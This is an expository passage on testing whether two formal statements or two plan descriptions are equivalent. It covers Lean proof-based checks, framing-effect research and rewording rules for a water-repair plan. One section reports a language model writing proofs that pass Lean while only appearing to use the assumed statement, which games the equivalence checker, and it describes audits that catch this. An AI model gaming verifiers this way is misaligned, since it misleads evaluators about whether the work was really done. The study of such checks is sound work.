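Liu and colleagues looked for a test between these extremes. Their BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence) counts two statements as equivalent if a limited set of moves can turn each into the other. With no moves allowed, it reduces to definitional equality. For each direction, the program does the following:

1. It assumes the other statement without proof.
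2. It runs a Lean command that searches the library and the assumptions for a fact that finishes the proof.
3. If that fails, a language model proposes short proofs using only eleven of Lean's proof commands.
4. It accepts the direction if at least one proof succeeds and uses the other statement.

One of their examples is the theorem that every finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One version states the condition as the number of elements being even, and the other as that number leaving remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof assumes the first version and derives the second by converting the remainder condition into evenness, so it takes the existence of the element from the assumption without proving it.

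On the 200 labelled pairs, BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent ones and none of the other 130. A majority vote among 16 answers from the language model DeepSeek-V2.5 accepted 60 of the 70, but also 25 of the 130.

In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) replaced BEq's language model with a fixed sequence of proof strategies, which makes the verdict deterministic. They call the result BEq+. BEq's search command can finish a proof with library facts alone, so it can make "unrelated true theorems" equivalent. In BEq+, the command succeeds only if it uses the other statement. If it fails, BEq+ tries to match the two conclusions and derive one set of hypotheses from the other. If that also fails, it tries to derive the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate result and prove the goal from there.

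The ProofNetVerif benchmark contains 3,752 translations that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original exercise. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the test accepts. The restricted search command alone had 100% precision and 30.9% recall. BEq+ raised recall to 48.3%, but precision fell to 98.0%, so 2.0% of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent.

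Similar compromises are still in use. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translating between proof assistants, also runs BEq with a fixed sequence of commands. *ProofBridge* (2025) combines definitional equality with a bounded form of provable equality.

Even with a restricted proof search, BEq+ accepts some pairs whose statements differ in meaning. In one pair from ProofNetVerif, the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside two open sets that don't overlap. The candidate states that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. To derive the candidate from the reference, the proof applies the reference, but only after showing that the sets are disjoint, which is already the candidate's conclusion. In the other direction, the written proof names the candidate, but Lean fills that step from a hypothesis, and a library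 theorem proves the rest. Li and colleagues found that the candidate never appears in the finished proof, so checking that a proof mentions a statement doesn't show that the proof needed it.

### Deciding in advance which steps count

Li and colleagues therefore fix the permitted steps before any prover runs. Two statements are equivalent under their relation, SemantEq, if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

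- Logical rearrangement replaces part of a statement with something equivalent by logic alone, such as "B and A" for "A and B". Both forms must contain the same basic claims, and each claim must make a difference to the truth of the whole.
- Bridge rewriting uses a library theorem of the form "*u* equals *v*" or "*u* if and only if *v*" to replace one side with the other. The theorem linking "even" to "remainder 0" is a bridge.
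- A change of variables adds a new "for every *y*" in front of the statement, or replaces a variable under "for every *x*" with a particular term.
- Structural weakening makes a statement say less, for instance by dropping one of two joined claims or adding a hypothesis. It can also remove a hypothesis that the others already imply.

A change of variables or a weakening can lose content, so the definition requires chains in both directions. Every permitted step from S to T guarantees that S implies T. A chain from P to Q therefore proves that P implies Q, and a chain from Q to P proves the converse, so any pair that SemantEq accepts is logically equivalent.

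In one olympiad problem, the reference states that 1/90 times a certain sum of 90 terms equals 1/tan(1°), and the candidate divides each term by 90 instead. One bridge in the chain turns (1/*a*)·*b* into *b*/*a*, and another moves the division inside the sum. The chain leaves the trigonometric identity unchanged and never proves it.

The converse fails because some logically equivalent pairs have no chain unless a bridge supplies one. One example is "every natural number is at least 0" and the same sentence with "and every natural number equals itself" added. A prover that uses arithmetic can add the extra claim, but a chain without bridges has to remain valid whatever the symbols mean. If "at least" is read as a relation that always holds and "equals" as one that never holds, the shorter statement is true and the longer one is false, so no such chain leads from the shorter to the longer.

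Bridges are the weak point of the definition. Li and colleagues assume that the library's equations and "if and only if" theorems link expressions that mathematicians regard as saying the same thing, but they acknowledge that this isn't always true in Mathlib. Some bridges also have hypotheses, and if any fact in the library can be used to prove them, such a bridge can connect any two statements that can be proved equivalent from the library. Their program, SemantEq-Eval, therefore limits which facts can be used to prove a bridge's hypotheses and adds four audits. The relevance audit runs before the search, and the other three check every proof the search finds. The program evaluates a proof by its proof term, the complete proof object that the kernel checks, because the commands that produced it may not show everything the proof relies on.

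The team tested the audits on 100 non-equivalent pairs. Fifty came from ProofNetVerif, and the team made the other fifty by adding an easily proved claim to a real statement, pairing a real statement with a different theorem, or using contradictory hypotheses.

| Audit | What it refuses | Bad pairs accepted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | a direction in which the search can prove part of the goal unaided, and the other statement doesn't assert that part | 19 |
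| Proof-term grading | a proof that relies on library facts outside the permitted kinds | 8 |
| Explosion check | a proof that derives a contradiction and concludes the goal from it | 3 |
| Replay | a proof that still works when the program withholds the other statement | 2 |

The program accepted none of the 100 pairs with all four audits and 35 without any of them. BEq+ accepted 54, but that is a poor estimate of its error rate in ordinary use, because the set includes all ten of its false acceptances from the test data and many pairs that the team built to exploit this weakness.

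The comparison on the ProofNetVerif test split is more representative. It covers 1,303 pairs. The team reviewed the pairs that the benchmark labelled equivalent and relabelled 102 of them as non-equivalent.

| Labels | Program | Equivalent pairs accepted | Other pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
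| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval accepted 242 pairs under either set of labels. Its recall is higher under the revised labels only because 102 pairs it had failed to accept no longer count as equivalent. The team reviewed 88 of those pairs because its own programs had not accepted them, so the revised recall of 65.6% is probably too high. The advantage in precision doesn't depend on the review. Precision still isn't perfect, since the team knows of one false acceptance in the validation split, which the table leaves out.

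### Letting a language model write the proofs

Giving the search 8.9 times as much computing time lets it prove at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs, because many of the missed pairs need a step it can't take, such as constructing a new object. A language model can take such steps, but it can also find the shortcuts that the restrictions were meant to exclude.

Li and colleagues asked GPT 5.6 Sol to prove both directions for those 407 pairs and for 104 non-equivalent ones, under four different prompts. One prompt asked for the shortest proof that Lean would accept, and another required only a correct proof. Under these two prompts, the model gave valid proofs of both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs.

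Some proofs only appear to use the other statement. In an exercise on groups, the reference statement is that the centre of a product is isomorphic to the product of the centres, meaning that the two have the same structure. The candidate statement is that they are equal as sets. The model's proof unpacks the reference and names the result, but never uses it and finishes with a library theorem.

Other proofs do use the statement they assume, but in a way unrelated to its subject. In one example, the reference theorem covers all partially ordered sets, while the candidate covers only linearly ordered ones, in which any two elements are comparable. The model derived the general theorem by applying the narrow one to truth values, one of which was the claim it wanted to prove. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the two theorems make the same claim.

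A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, checks how each finished proof uses the other statement and the library. It rejected both of these proofs and accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt. Under the prompt that asked the model to carry the content of one statement over to the other, it certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, while the search certified 266. Using a stronger prover can therefore raise recall without loosening the standard for accepting proofs.

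The zero out of 104 is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of those pairs came up for review partly because this same program had certified them in at most one direction. If the program wrongly certified a pair in both directions, only the team's separate screen with a language model could have caught it. Otherwise, the pair would have kept its "equivalent" label and counted as a success.

Deciding whether a description restates a condition or adds a claim also takes judgement. In the reference for a 1983 olympiad problem, the functions have positive values by definition. The candidate allows any real function and includes positivity among the conditions that characterise the solutions. A handwritten proof shows that the two are logically equivalent, and a strong language model agreed. The audit still refused the pair after four rounds of revision, because positivity is a claim about the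 solutions in the candidate but an assumption in the reference. When the team moved positivity into a hypothesis, both directions passed. The team relabelled the original pair as non-equivalent, but a reader who cares only about the mathematics could reasonably disagree.

In all these tests, a rejection doesn't prove that the statements differ, because it means only that no proof passed the search and the audits. Under the most successful prompt, SemantEq-ProofAudit failed to certify 77 equivalent pairs, and for 57 of them the model had written a valid proof that the audit rejected in at least one direction. An acceptance shows only that the candidate agrees with the formal reference, not that it matches the original text, so a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference passes. Poiroux and colleagues found formalisation errors in 118 of the 371 references in published Lean 4 versions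 of the ProofNet benchmark.

### The same problem for plans

Suppose a simple formal model of the water network is deterministic. Plan 1 is to replace the leaking pipe, and plan 2 is to abandon it and connect the line to a neighbouring main. If a planner proves that each plan gives the 600 households safe water, then "plan 1 succeeds" and "plan 2 succeeds" are both theorems, so each implies the other. The same holds for any two plans that provably reach the goal, and for any two that provably fail.

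Comparing the runs that each plan permits avoids this problem. "This run complies with plan 1" is true of some runs and false of others, so the assumptions alone don't determine whether it is true. For example, if the crew replaces the pipe without touching the neighbouring main, the run complies with plan 1 but violates plan 2.

A proof can again accept too much if its assumptions are too strong. If we assume that crews always notify households before they shut a valve, every run that the "and" version of the repair permits also complies with the original, so the two are logically equivalent under that assumption. But the assumption supplies the safeguard that the rewording lost. As in the olympiad problem, one text states a condition that the other leaves to the background.

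A list of permitted steps could expose this substitution. SemantEq covers only mathematical statements, so the following list for plans is an extrapolation:

- Rearrangement: move clauses, replace "if *p*, do *a*" with "do *a* unless not *p*", or express the order of steps differently. The actions and conditions stay the same, and the ordering constraints keep the same transitive closure.
- Glossary rewriting: replace a phrase with another that a fixed list identifies with it. "Valve A" may become "every valve that supplies the line" if the list says that A is the only one.
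- Change of labels or range: rename a label that the plan itself introduced, or apply an instruction about every valve to one particular valve. Names painted on real valves stay as they are.
- Weakening: drop a step, a duty or an ordering constraint. This leads from a stricter plan to a looser one and never back.

Someone has to read the glossary, because an entry can have the right form and still be unsafe. For example, "The crew shuts the valve if and only if it notifies the households and then shuts the valve" would make a plan that omits the notification count as equivalent to one that includes it. Reading the glossary is feasible for plans, at least, since a repair plan might need a dozen entries, compared with the 139,933 theorems that Liu and colleagues counted in Mathlib.

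Applied to the water-main plan, the steps give these results:

| Compared with the original | Chain from the original | Chain back to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered version | rearrangement | rearrangement |
| "And" version | spell out "notify before replacing the pipe", then drop "notify before shutting the valve" | none |
| "Only if" version | drop the duty to reopen the valve after a pass, then rearrange | none |
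| Neighbouring main | none | none |

Recording the two directions separately is useful, as *AIProver* does when it gives half credit to a candidate that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference. A chain in one direction shows that the "and" version permits everything the original permits, and the lack of a chain back suggests where to look for a difference witness.

The check would still reject some rewordings that permit exactly the same runs. For example, no permitted step can add the redundant sentence about reopening the valve before sending trucks, even though no run of the plan includes both. If the results in mathematics are any guide, most of these false rejections will be of the more thorough rewordings, which are also the most useful for testing an approver.

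Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *ASSESS* that proof-based methods give no measure of similarity when a proof fails, and they propose a graded score. A score could help a tester choose which rejected pairs to re-examine, but it can't certify any of them, since replacing "then" with "and" barely changes the text but can change the plan's meaning. When a proof fails for a pair of plans, it is better to search for a difference witness, which would show that the pair is not equivalent. A tester who finds neither a chain nor a witness should record the pair as undecided and leave it out of the test.

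Plan descriptions also lack the trusted reference these methods start from. The tester has to formalise both texts, and a chain connects only the two formalisations. If the translation drops "before shutting the valve" from both, the chain will still be valid.

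## Descriptions that agree in truth but tell the reader different things

Suppose both formalisations are faithful and the proof is sound, so the two descriptions permit the same runs. An approver may still have good reason to treat them differently. She may draw conclusions from the writer's choice of one true wording over another. She may miss an equivalence that depends on a calculation few people would do in their heads. The proof also assumes a particular reading of every number in the text, and she may read some of them differently. Psychologists have argued for more than forty years about how people interpret the numbers and the choice of words, mostly over one problem.

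### The disease problem

In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes for fighting an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people in the United States. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved (the gain frame), and another in terms of deaths (the loss frame).

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is |
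| Loss frame | "400 people will die" | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do |

On the usual reading, every option in the disease problem saves 200 people on average. *Exactly* (2013), a post by Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson on the research blog Data Colada, reports the original result: 72% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 22% in the loss frame. The effect itself is well established. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* put its standardised size at 0.69, compared with 0.60 in the earlier Many Labs project.

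The framing effect violates description invariance only if the two frames describe the same options. The usual argument that they do is that if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls this "proof by arithmetic" and points out that it works only with "exactly" in front of every number.

### Exactly 200, or at least 200?

People often use a number as a minimum. Someone who says she has 20 dollars for the taxi isn't lying if she has 25. On that reading, the two sure options differ. Suppose 250 of the 600 people survive. Then "at least 200 people will be saved" is true, but "at least 400 people will die" is false, since only 350 die. The gain frame means 200 or more survivors and the loss frame means 200 or fewer, so both are true only if exactly 200 survive. Someone can therefore sensibly take the sure option in the gain frame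 and the gamble in the loss frame.

Mandel tested this in an experiment published in 2014. Participants chose between plans for 600 people in a war-torn region, then said what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Of these participants, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The frame affected choices only among those who answered "at least". Most participants (76%) had chosen the option that was better under their own reading.

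The text around a number can change how people read it. The gamble accounts for all 600 people, while the sure option leaves some of them out, as *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also notes. When Mandel included the missing people ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), 59% read the number as exact and only 24% as a minimum, and the frame no longer affected choices. In another experiment, he explained the number by saying that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available. With this explanation, 71% of those in the gain frame read "200" as "at most 200", and 64% of those in the loss frame read "400" as "at least 400". These readings are equivalent, since at most 200 of 600 people survive exactly when at least 400 die. Adding one fact can therefore make a pair equivalent for most readers without changing either sentence.

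Mandel weakened his evidence by asking people how they read the numbers straight after they chose. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, object that people may have picked the reading that justified their choice. They cite an earlier experiment by Claus that put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about the numbers. In that experiment, 79% of participants reported an exact reading, and the frame affected their choices as well as those of the other participants.

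A more direct test is to write "exactly" into the options. Mandel also did this, with about 38 people per group, and Joe and Leif report his figures. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 22 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the original 32.

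Joe and Leif repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses the same word in a yearly classroom version. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. Claus and Walch used the German word *genau* with 52 students, who each saw both frames, and 51.9% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 34.6% in the loss frame.

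Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2015), in *Framing Effects are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, also tried to remove the ambiguity by training participants to fill in whatever an option left unsaid, so that 200 saved out of 600 meant 400 dead. The framing effect persisted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it arises because readers leave the other 400 people's fate open.

In the largest of these experiments (DeKay, 2026, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*), 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied which half of each option the text stated. For the sure option, the good half is the people saved and the bad half is the people lost. For the gamble, the good half is the chance of saving everyone and the bad half is the chance of saving no one.

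| What the texts stated | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| All of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |
| Gain: good half of the sure option, bad half of the gamble. Loss: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
| Gain: bad half of the sure option, good half of the gamble. Loss: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

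The last two rows should concern anyone who writes rewordings. None of these texts is false, yet choosing what to leave out changed the share taking the gamble from 11.3% to 82.3%, or reversed the effect. The second row is evidence against Mandel's explanation, which predicts no difference once the texts are complete. Several earlier studies had found no difference, but DeKay notes that they typically had fewer than 100 participants reading complete options.

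Even the complete texts don't use the same words. In the gain frame 400 people are "not saved", and in the loss frame they "die". DeKay compared eight models, and the only one that accounts for the remaining effect treats such negations as milder than flat outcomes like "none saved". An option scores +1 if the text states only its good half, −1 if only its bad half and 0 if both, and readers lean towards the option with the higher score. That alone predicts no effect for complete texts. If a factor *f* below 1 shrinks the contrast between the halves of the sure option, the predicted effect for complete texts is 1 − *f* times the standard one. The data give *f* = 0.61, so the prediction is about two fifths of the standard effect, close to what the table shows. (DeKay had not registered this model in advance, though it also did well on the data from an earlier experiment.)

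Psychologists still dispute how much of the effect comes from "at least", but a tester doesn't need to settle that. If a text doesn't say whether a number is exact or a limit, it is undetermined whether the pair is equivalent, so the certificate should record the reading and both texts should state it so that the approver sees it. For example, "Exactly 200 of the 600 households keep their water and exactly 400 lose it" makes the reading of both numbers explicit. If the plan sets a limit, the rewording has to reverse it. "At least 200 households keep their water" matches "at most 400 lose it", not "at least 400 lose it".

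Two texts can differ in tone even when their reading is fixed. Claus and Walch compared the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most", which set the same upper limit. With "up to", 59.2% of participants chose the sure option in the gain frame and 44.9% in the loss frame, the usual pattern. With "at most", the pattern reversed, to 42.3% and 55.8%. Participants' estimates of the smallest and largest possible numbers did not differ between the two phrases. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be. A tester could certify the two phrases as logically equivalent and attribute a changed verdict to wording, unless the choice of phrase also gives the approver some evidence about the plan.

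### What the choice of words gives away

A 4-ounce cup with 2 ounces of water in it is both half full and half empty. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but speakers don't choose between them at random. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. The experimenter then asked the participant to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. Similarly, listeners who are told that a glass is half empty tend to conclude that it used to be full.

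Sher and McKenzie concluded in 2006 that logical equivalence is too weak a standard for calling a framing effect irrational. The descriptions must also have information equivalence, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which wording the speaker chose. They call a failure of this condition information leakage. Speakers leak their opinions as well as their points of comparison. When people were asked to describe a research team's record to a manager, they were more likely to count its successes if they had read that the team was strong than if they had read that it was weak.

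The same idea may explain the standard finding that people rate ground beef as better tasting and less greasy when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) proposes that "75% lean" suggests to buyers that ordinary beef is less lean, while "25% fat" suggests that ordinary beef is less fatty, so they compare the same beef with a different standard depending on the label.

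Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are enough to produce the effect, using 414 students and a basketball player.

1. One set of students rated a player who "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots". His average value to the team was 4.93 out of 10 in the first wording and 3.42 in the second.
2. Another set read one of the two wordings and estimated what a typical player achieves. Those who read "made" put the typical player at 42% of shots made, and those who read "missed" put him at 49%.
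3. Each student in a third set received one of those estimates as background, and read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. The average rating was 5.50 when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed".

The framing effect still appeared in the third set, where nobody saw a one-sided description of the player. The gap was 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 in the first set, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, students who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect for the player, presumably because they already knew what a typical player achieves. The same students did not show a smaller effect in a medical example.

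Plan descriptions can leak information in the same way. Suppose the water company's proposers can write either "540 of the 600 households will have water again by evening" or "60 of the 600 households will have no water overnight". The approver wants to know whether this repair is better than the company's usual ones, and before reading the description she thinks the chances are even. Her conclusion should depend on the proposers' habits in choosing between the two descriptions. In this table, the last two columns follow by Bayes' rule from the other figures, which are invented.

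| Proposers' habits | Positive wording if the plan is better / worse than usual | Chance it is better, after the positive wording | Chance it is better, after the negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% / 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Keen to get approval | 95% / 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Always positive | 100% / 100% | 50% | the wording never occurs |
| Coin toss | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% |

When proposers are candid, an approver makes no mistake by passing one text and sending the other back. When the proposer's interests conflict with hers, she learns almost nothing from the flattering wording, because nearly every proposer uses it, but the unflattering wording keeps its full weight as evidence. If she mistakes a keen proposer for a candid one, she will give the flattering wording too much weight. The coin-toss row is the only one in which both wordings are used and are equally uninformative.

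Careful readers can be sensitive to such cues too. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 adults a report on research showing that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. One version said that girls do "just as well as" boys, and the other reversed the order. The two are logically equivalent, but the group that comes second sounds like the standard. The researchers then asked which group was naturally more skilled, and later which part of the report had influenced the answer. Among the 29% who did not name the comparison as an influence, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did name it, the figures were 51% and 29%.

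The researchers also measured how well each participant could infer a speaker's beliefs from such sentences. Participants whose answer followed the wording got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for the others. They also did better in a second experiment, which used groups with no stereotype about mathematics. In that experiment, participants who noticed the comparison were no longer less affected by the wording, which suggests that some readers in the first experiment had noticed the hint and rejected it. An invariance test that ignores leakage could therefore penalize the approvers who understand language best.

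Part of the measure in that study could also be used to check rewordings. Participants read what a journalist believed and chose which of two equivalent sentences he would be more likely to write. A tester could show a few independent readers both descriptions of a plan and ask which one a supporter of the plan would write. If the readers agree much more often than chance, the descriptions probably lack information equivalence.

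The tester can choose at random which wording the approver sees, and tell her so. Random choice makes the wording uninformative, but an approver who doesn't know about it will read the text as she reads any other. Even an approver who knows may still draw inferences from the wording, since Leong and colleagues think that these inferences are mostly unconscious. Stating the standard of comparison in both texts also helps, for example "repairs of this kind usually restore 500 households by evening". The certificate should record who or what chose the wording, what the approver knew about that choice, and which comparisons both texts supplied.

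### The case for invariance

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that leakage explains the disease problem. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same frame, so a leakage account would have to explain why a writer's preference for "saved" over "die" is evidence for the sure programme and against the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues are also unconvinced by the "at least" reading, since similar framing effects occur with monetary gambles, where a sure gain is unlikely to mean "this sum or more".

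Another argument for invariance is that frame-dependent choices can cost money when someone makes them together. Suppose a person prefers a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and prefers a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, her choices give her a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options she rejected would have given her a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Her choices violate dominance, and neither leakage nor incomplete preferences can excuse that. McKenzie and colleagues accept that Kahneman and Tversky found people choosing this way, but doubt that pairs calibrated like this come up much outside the laboratory.

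Kahneman and Tversky also argued that people who give conflicting answers wish they hadn't. The evidence is mixed. In two experiments by Frisch, 69% and 47% of those who showed the effect in the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions deserved the same answer. In a newer experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently under "85% lean" and "15% fat", and only 15% of all participants changed a rating when they saw the two side by side. In the same group's version of the disease problem, people who had switched between the frames rated switching as slightly reasonable, and arguments for and against invariance hardly changed their minds. McKenzie and colleagues' studies are still unpublished, and their results for the disease problem come only from the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. They also cite a study by Nielsen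 and Rehbeck that took another approach and got rather different results.

For someone testing an approver, the best argument for invariance is more practical. An approver who responds to tone may be drawing a fair inference on average, but any proposer who learns which tone works can steer her. That is worth knowing even if she isn't being irrational. The certificate just has to record which kind of equivalence each pair has, because a changed verdict shows sensitivity to the wording itself if the pair is information equivalent, but may show sensitivity to what the wording implies if the pair is only logically equivalent.

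### Equivalences that take work to see

So far, readers have taken more from a text than its truth conditions. They can also take less. The logician Gottlob Frege described a stricter relation than logical equivalence in 1906, in a short survey of his doctrines. Two sentences stand in it if anyone who accepts either of them as true must immediately accept the other, assuming that she has no difficulty understanding them. For most adults, "exactly 200 of the 600 survive" and "exactly 400 of the 600 die" come close enough. This pair probably does not:

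> On each of three days, deliver four full truckloads of 3,000 litres and share the day's water equally among the 600 households.

> On each of three days, deliver 20 litres of water to each of the 600 households, in full truckloads of 3,000 litres.

Four loads of 3,000 litres make 12,000 litres, which is 20 litres for each of 600 households, so the two texts describe the same plan. Suppose the approver must refuse any plan that supplies less than 25 litres per household a day. With the second text, she can see at a glance that the plan falls 5 litres short. With the first, she has to multiply and divide to find this out, and on a busy day she may approve the plan. Her verdict would then depend on the wording because she missed a fact that the second text states and the first only implies, not because she liked one wording better.

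There is no limit to how much two equivalent descriptions can differ in what they tell a reader. "If 2⁶⁷ − 1 is a prime number, keep the valve shut; otherwise reopen it" is equivalent, given ordinary arithmetic, to "Reopen the valve", because 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287 and so is not prime. A checker with a good mathematical library could certify that the two are equivalent, but an approver who refuses the first text and asks why the condition is there has not made a mistake.

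Frege's relation is not transitive. A reader may see at once that A is equivalent to B and that B is equivalent to C, and still not see that A is equivalent to C. Thirty rearrangements, each of them obvious, can produce a text whose equivalence to the original is not obvious. The certificate should therefore limit the whole inference from one text to the other, rather than only checking that each step is easy. For example, it could allow a fixed number of steps, one arithmetical operation and no facts from outside the texts.

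The limit should depend on the approver, since an engineer with a spreadsheet open can reasonably be expected to work out more than a committee member with a printout. If the limit is too strict, only near-copies will pass. The tester can often avoid the problem by putting the derived figure in both texts. If both truck descriptions include "20 litres per household a day", the approver has nothing to calculate, and the texts can still differ as much in everything else.

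Where that isn't possible, the tester can record the inference and check afterwards whether the approver could make it. After the approver has given both verdicts, the tester shows her the two texts side by side and asks whether they describe the same plan. Her answer doesn't affect whether the texts are equivalent, because the certificate has already established that. But if she can't see the equivalence even then, a change in her verdict is weak evidence that the wording swayed her.

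## Producing rewordings that preserve the plan

To produce a pair for certification, a tester can edit the original description by fixed rules, ask a language model to paraphrase it, or write both descriptions from one formal plan. Mistakes enter at a different point in each method, so the checker has to look for them in different places.

### Fixed rules

Every mechanical rewording rule, such as "turn active sentences into passive ones", preserves a plan only under some condition. That condition usually depends on the plan's content, but a mechanical rule is applied regardless of content.

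| Rule | It preserves the plan if | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a label | the plan itself introduced the label, nothing else has the new name, and every occurrence changes | "Crew 1" becomes "the night crew" in a plan that already has a night crew |
| Reorder sentences | each sentence states its own place in the order and doesn't lean on its neighbours | "Drain the line. Replace the pipe." becomes "Replace the pipe. Drain the line." |
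| Turn active into passive | the sentence still names who acts, and words like "one" and "every" keep their scope | "The laboratory must clear the water" becomes "The water must be cleared", so the crew may clear it |
| Replace a figure by its complement | both texts fix the total, and every case falls into exactly one of the two groups | "540 of the 600 households keep tap water" becomes "60 households get water by truck", though some may get neither |
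| Convert units | the conversion is exact, or the rounding can't affect any step | "Keep the pressure below 60 psi" becomes "below 4 bar", which forbids 4.1 bar (about 59.5 psi) |
| Split or merge steps | the parts do what the whole did, and nothing can now happen between them that the whole ruled out | "Switch the hospital from main 1 to main 2" becomes "Disconnect the hospital from main 1. Connect it to main 2.", which allows hours without water |
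| Rewrite a conditional | every combination of conditions still leads to the same action | "If the test fails or the laboratory is closed, send trucks" becomes "Send trucks unless the test passes or the laboratory is open" |

The last failure is easy to miss. If the test fails while the laboratory is open, the original requires trucks but the rewording doesn't. Replacing "or" with "and" in the rewording corrects it. Scope errors introduced by the passive are just as easy to miss. "One inspector must check every valve" requires the same person to check all the valves, while "Every valve must be checked by one inspector" allows different inspectors to check different valves.

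Judging whether two sentences in a plan can be swapped requires knowledge of the work. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the shape of a cooling plate, rebuilds the simulation mesh and then runs the simulation. Each step is acceptable by itself, but if the agent runs the simulation before rebuilding the mesh, the simulation can still finish normally and produce a tidy report on the old shape.

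Published rules for preserving meaning often fail to preserve it, even for computer code, where meaning is exact. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 transformations that four earlier publications had presented as leaving a program's behaviour unchanged, checked each one by hand, and found that 23 changed what the code did. Nobody seems to have checked rules for English in the same way, but there's little reason to expect a better result.

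One response is to keep only very narrow rules. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of circuit descriptions, swaps the parts of a condition only when they are all joined by "and" or all joined by "or". Its other two rules rename identifiers consistently and add redundant brackets. The paper calls these rules "deliberately simple", but even the swapping rule can fail for plans. In a circuit, the parts of an "and" hold at the same moment, whereas a reader may take "and" in a plan to mean "and then". "Notify the households and shut the valve" may permit the same runs as "Shut the valve and notify the households", but that reader will think the steps have been reversed.

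### Free paraphrase by a language model

Most current tests ask a language model to write the rewording. A typical prompt, from *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), asks for five paraphrases "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". Banning negations removes one source of error but also excludes every rewording that turns "if" into "unless". Otherwise the prompt only states the goal, and the model has no way to check whether its paraphrases meet it.

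Here is an invented paraphrase of the water-main plan, of the kind such a prompt can produce:

> Tell the 600 households and shut valve A so that the pipe can be replaced and the water tested. If the test passes, the valve can be reopened; if not, it should stay shut, with water coming by truck.

The rewording reads better than the original, but it changes the plan in three ways. The first "and" drops the requirement that the notices come before the shut-off. "Can be reopened" replaces a duty with a permission, so the crew may leave the valve shut even when the water is clean. "Should stay shut" can be read as advice, whereas the original gave an instruction.

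Two other errors are common enough to check for specifically. The first is dropping "only". "Enter the trench only if the line has drained" forbids entry before the line has drained. Without "only", it tells people to enter if the line has drained, but doesn't forbid entry before then. The second is changing the scope of "all" and "not". "The pumps must not all run at night" allows some of them to run, but many readers will take "All the pumps must not run at night" as a ban on every pump.

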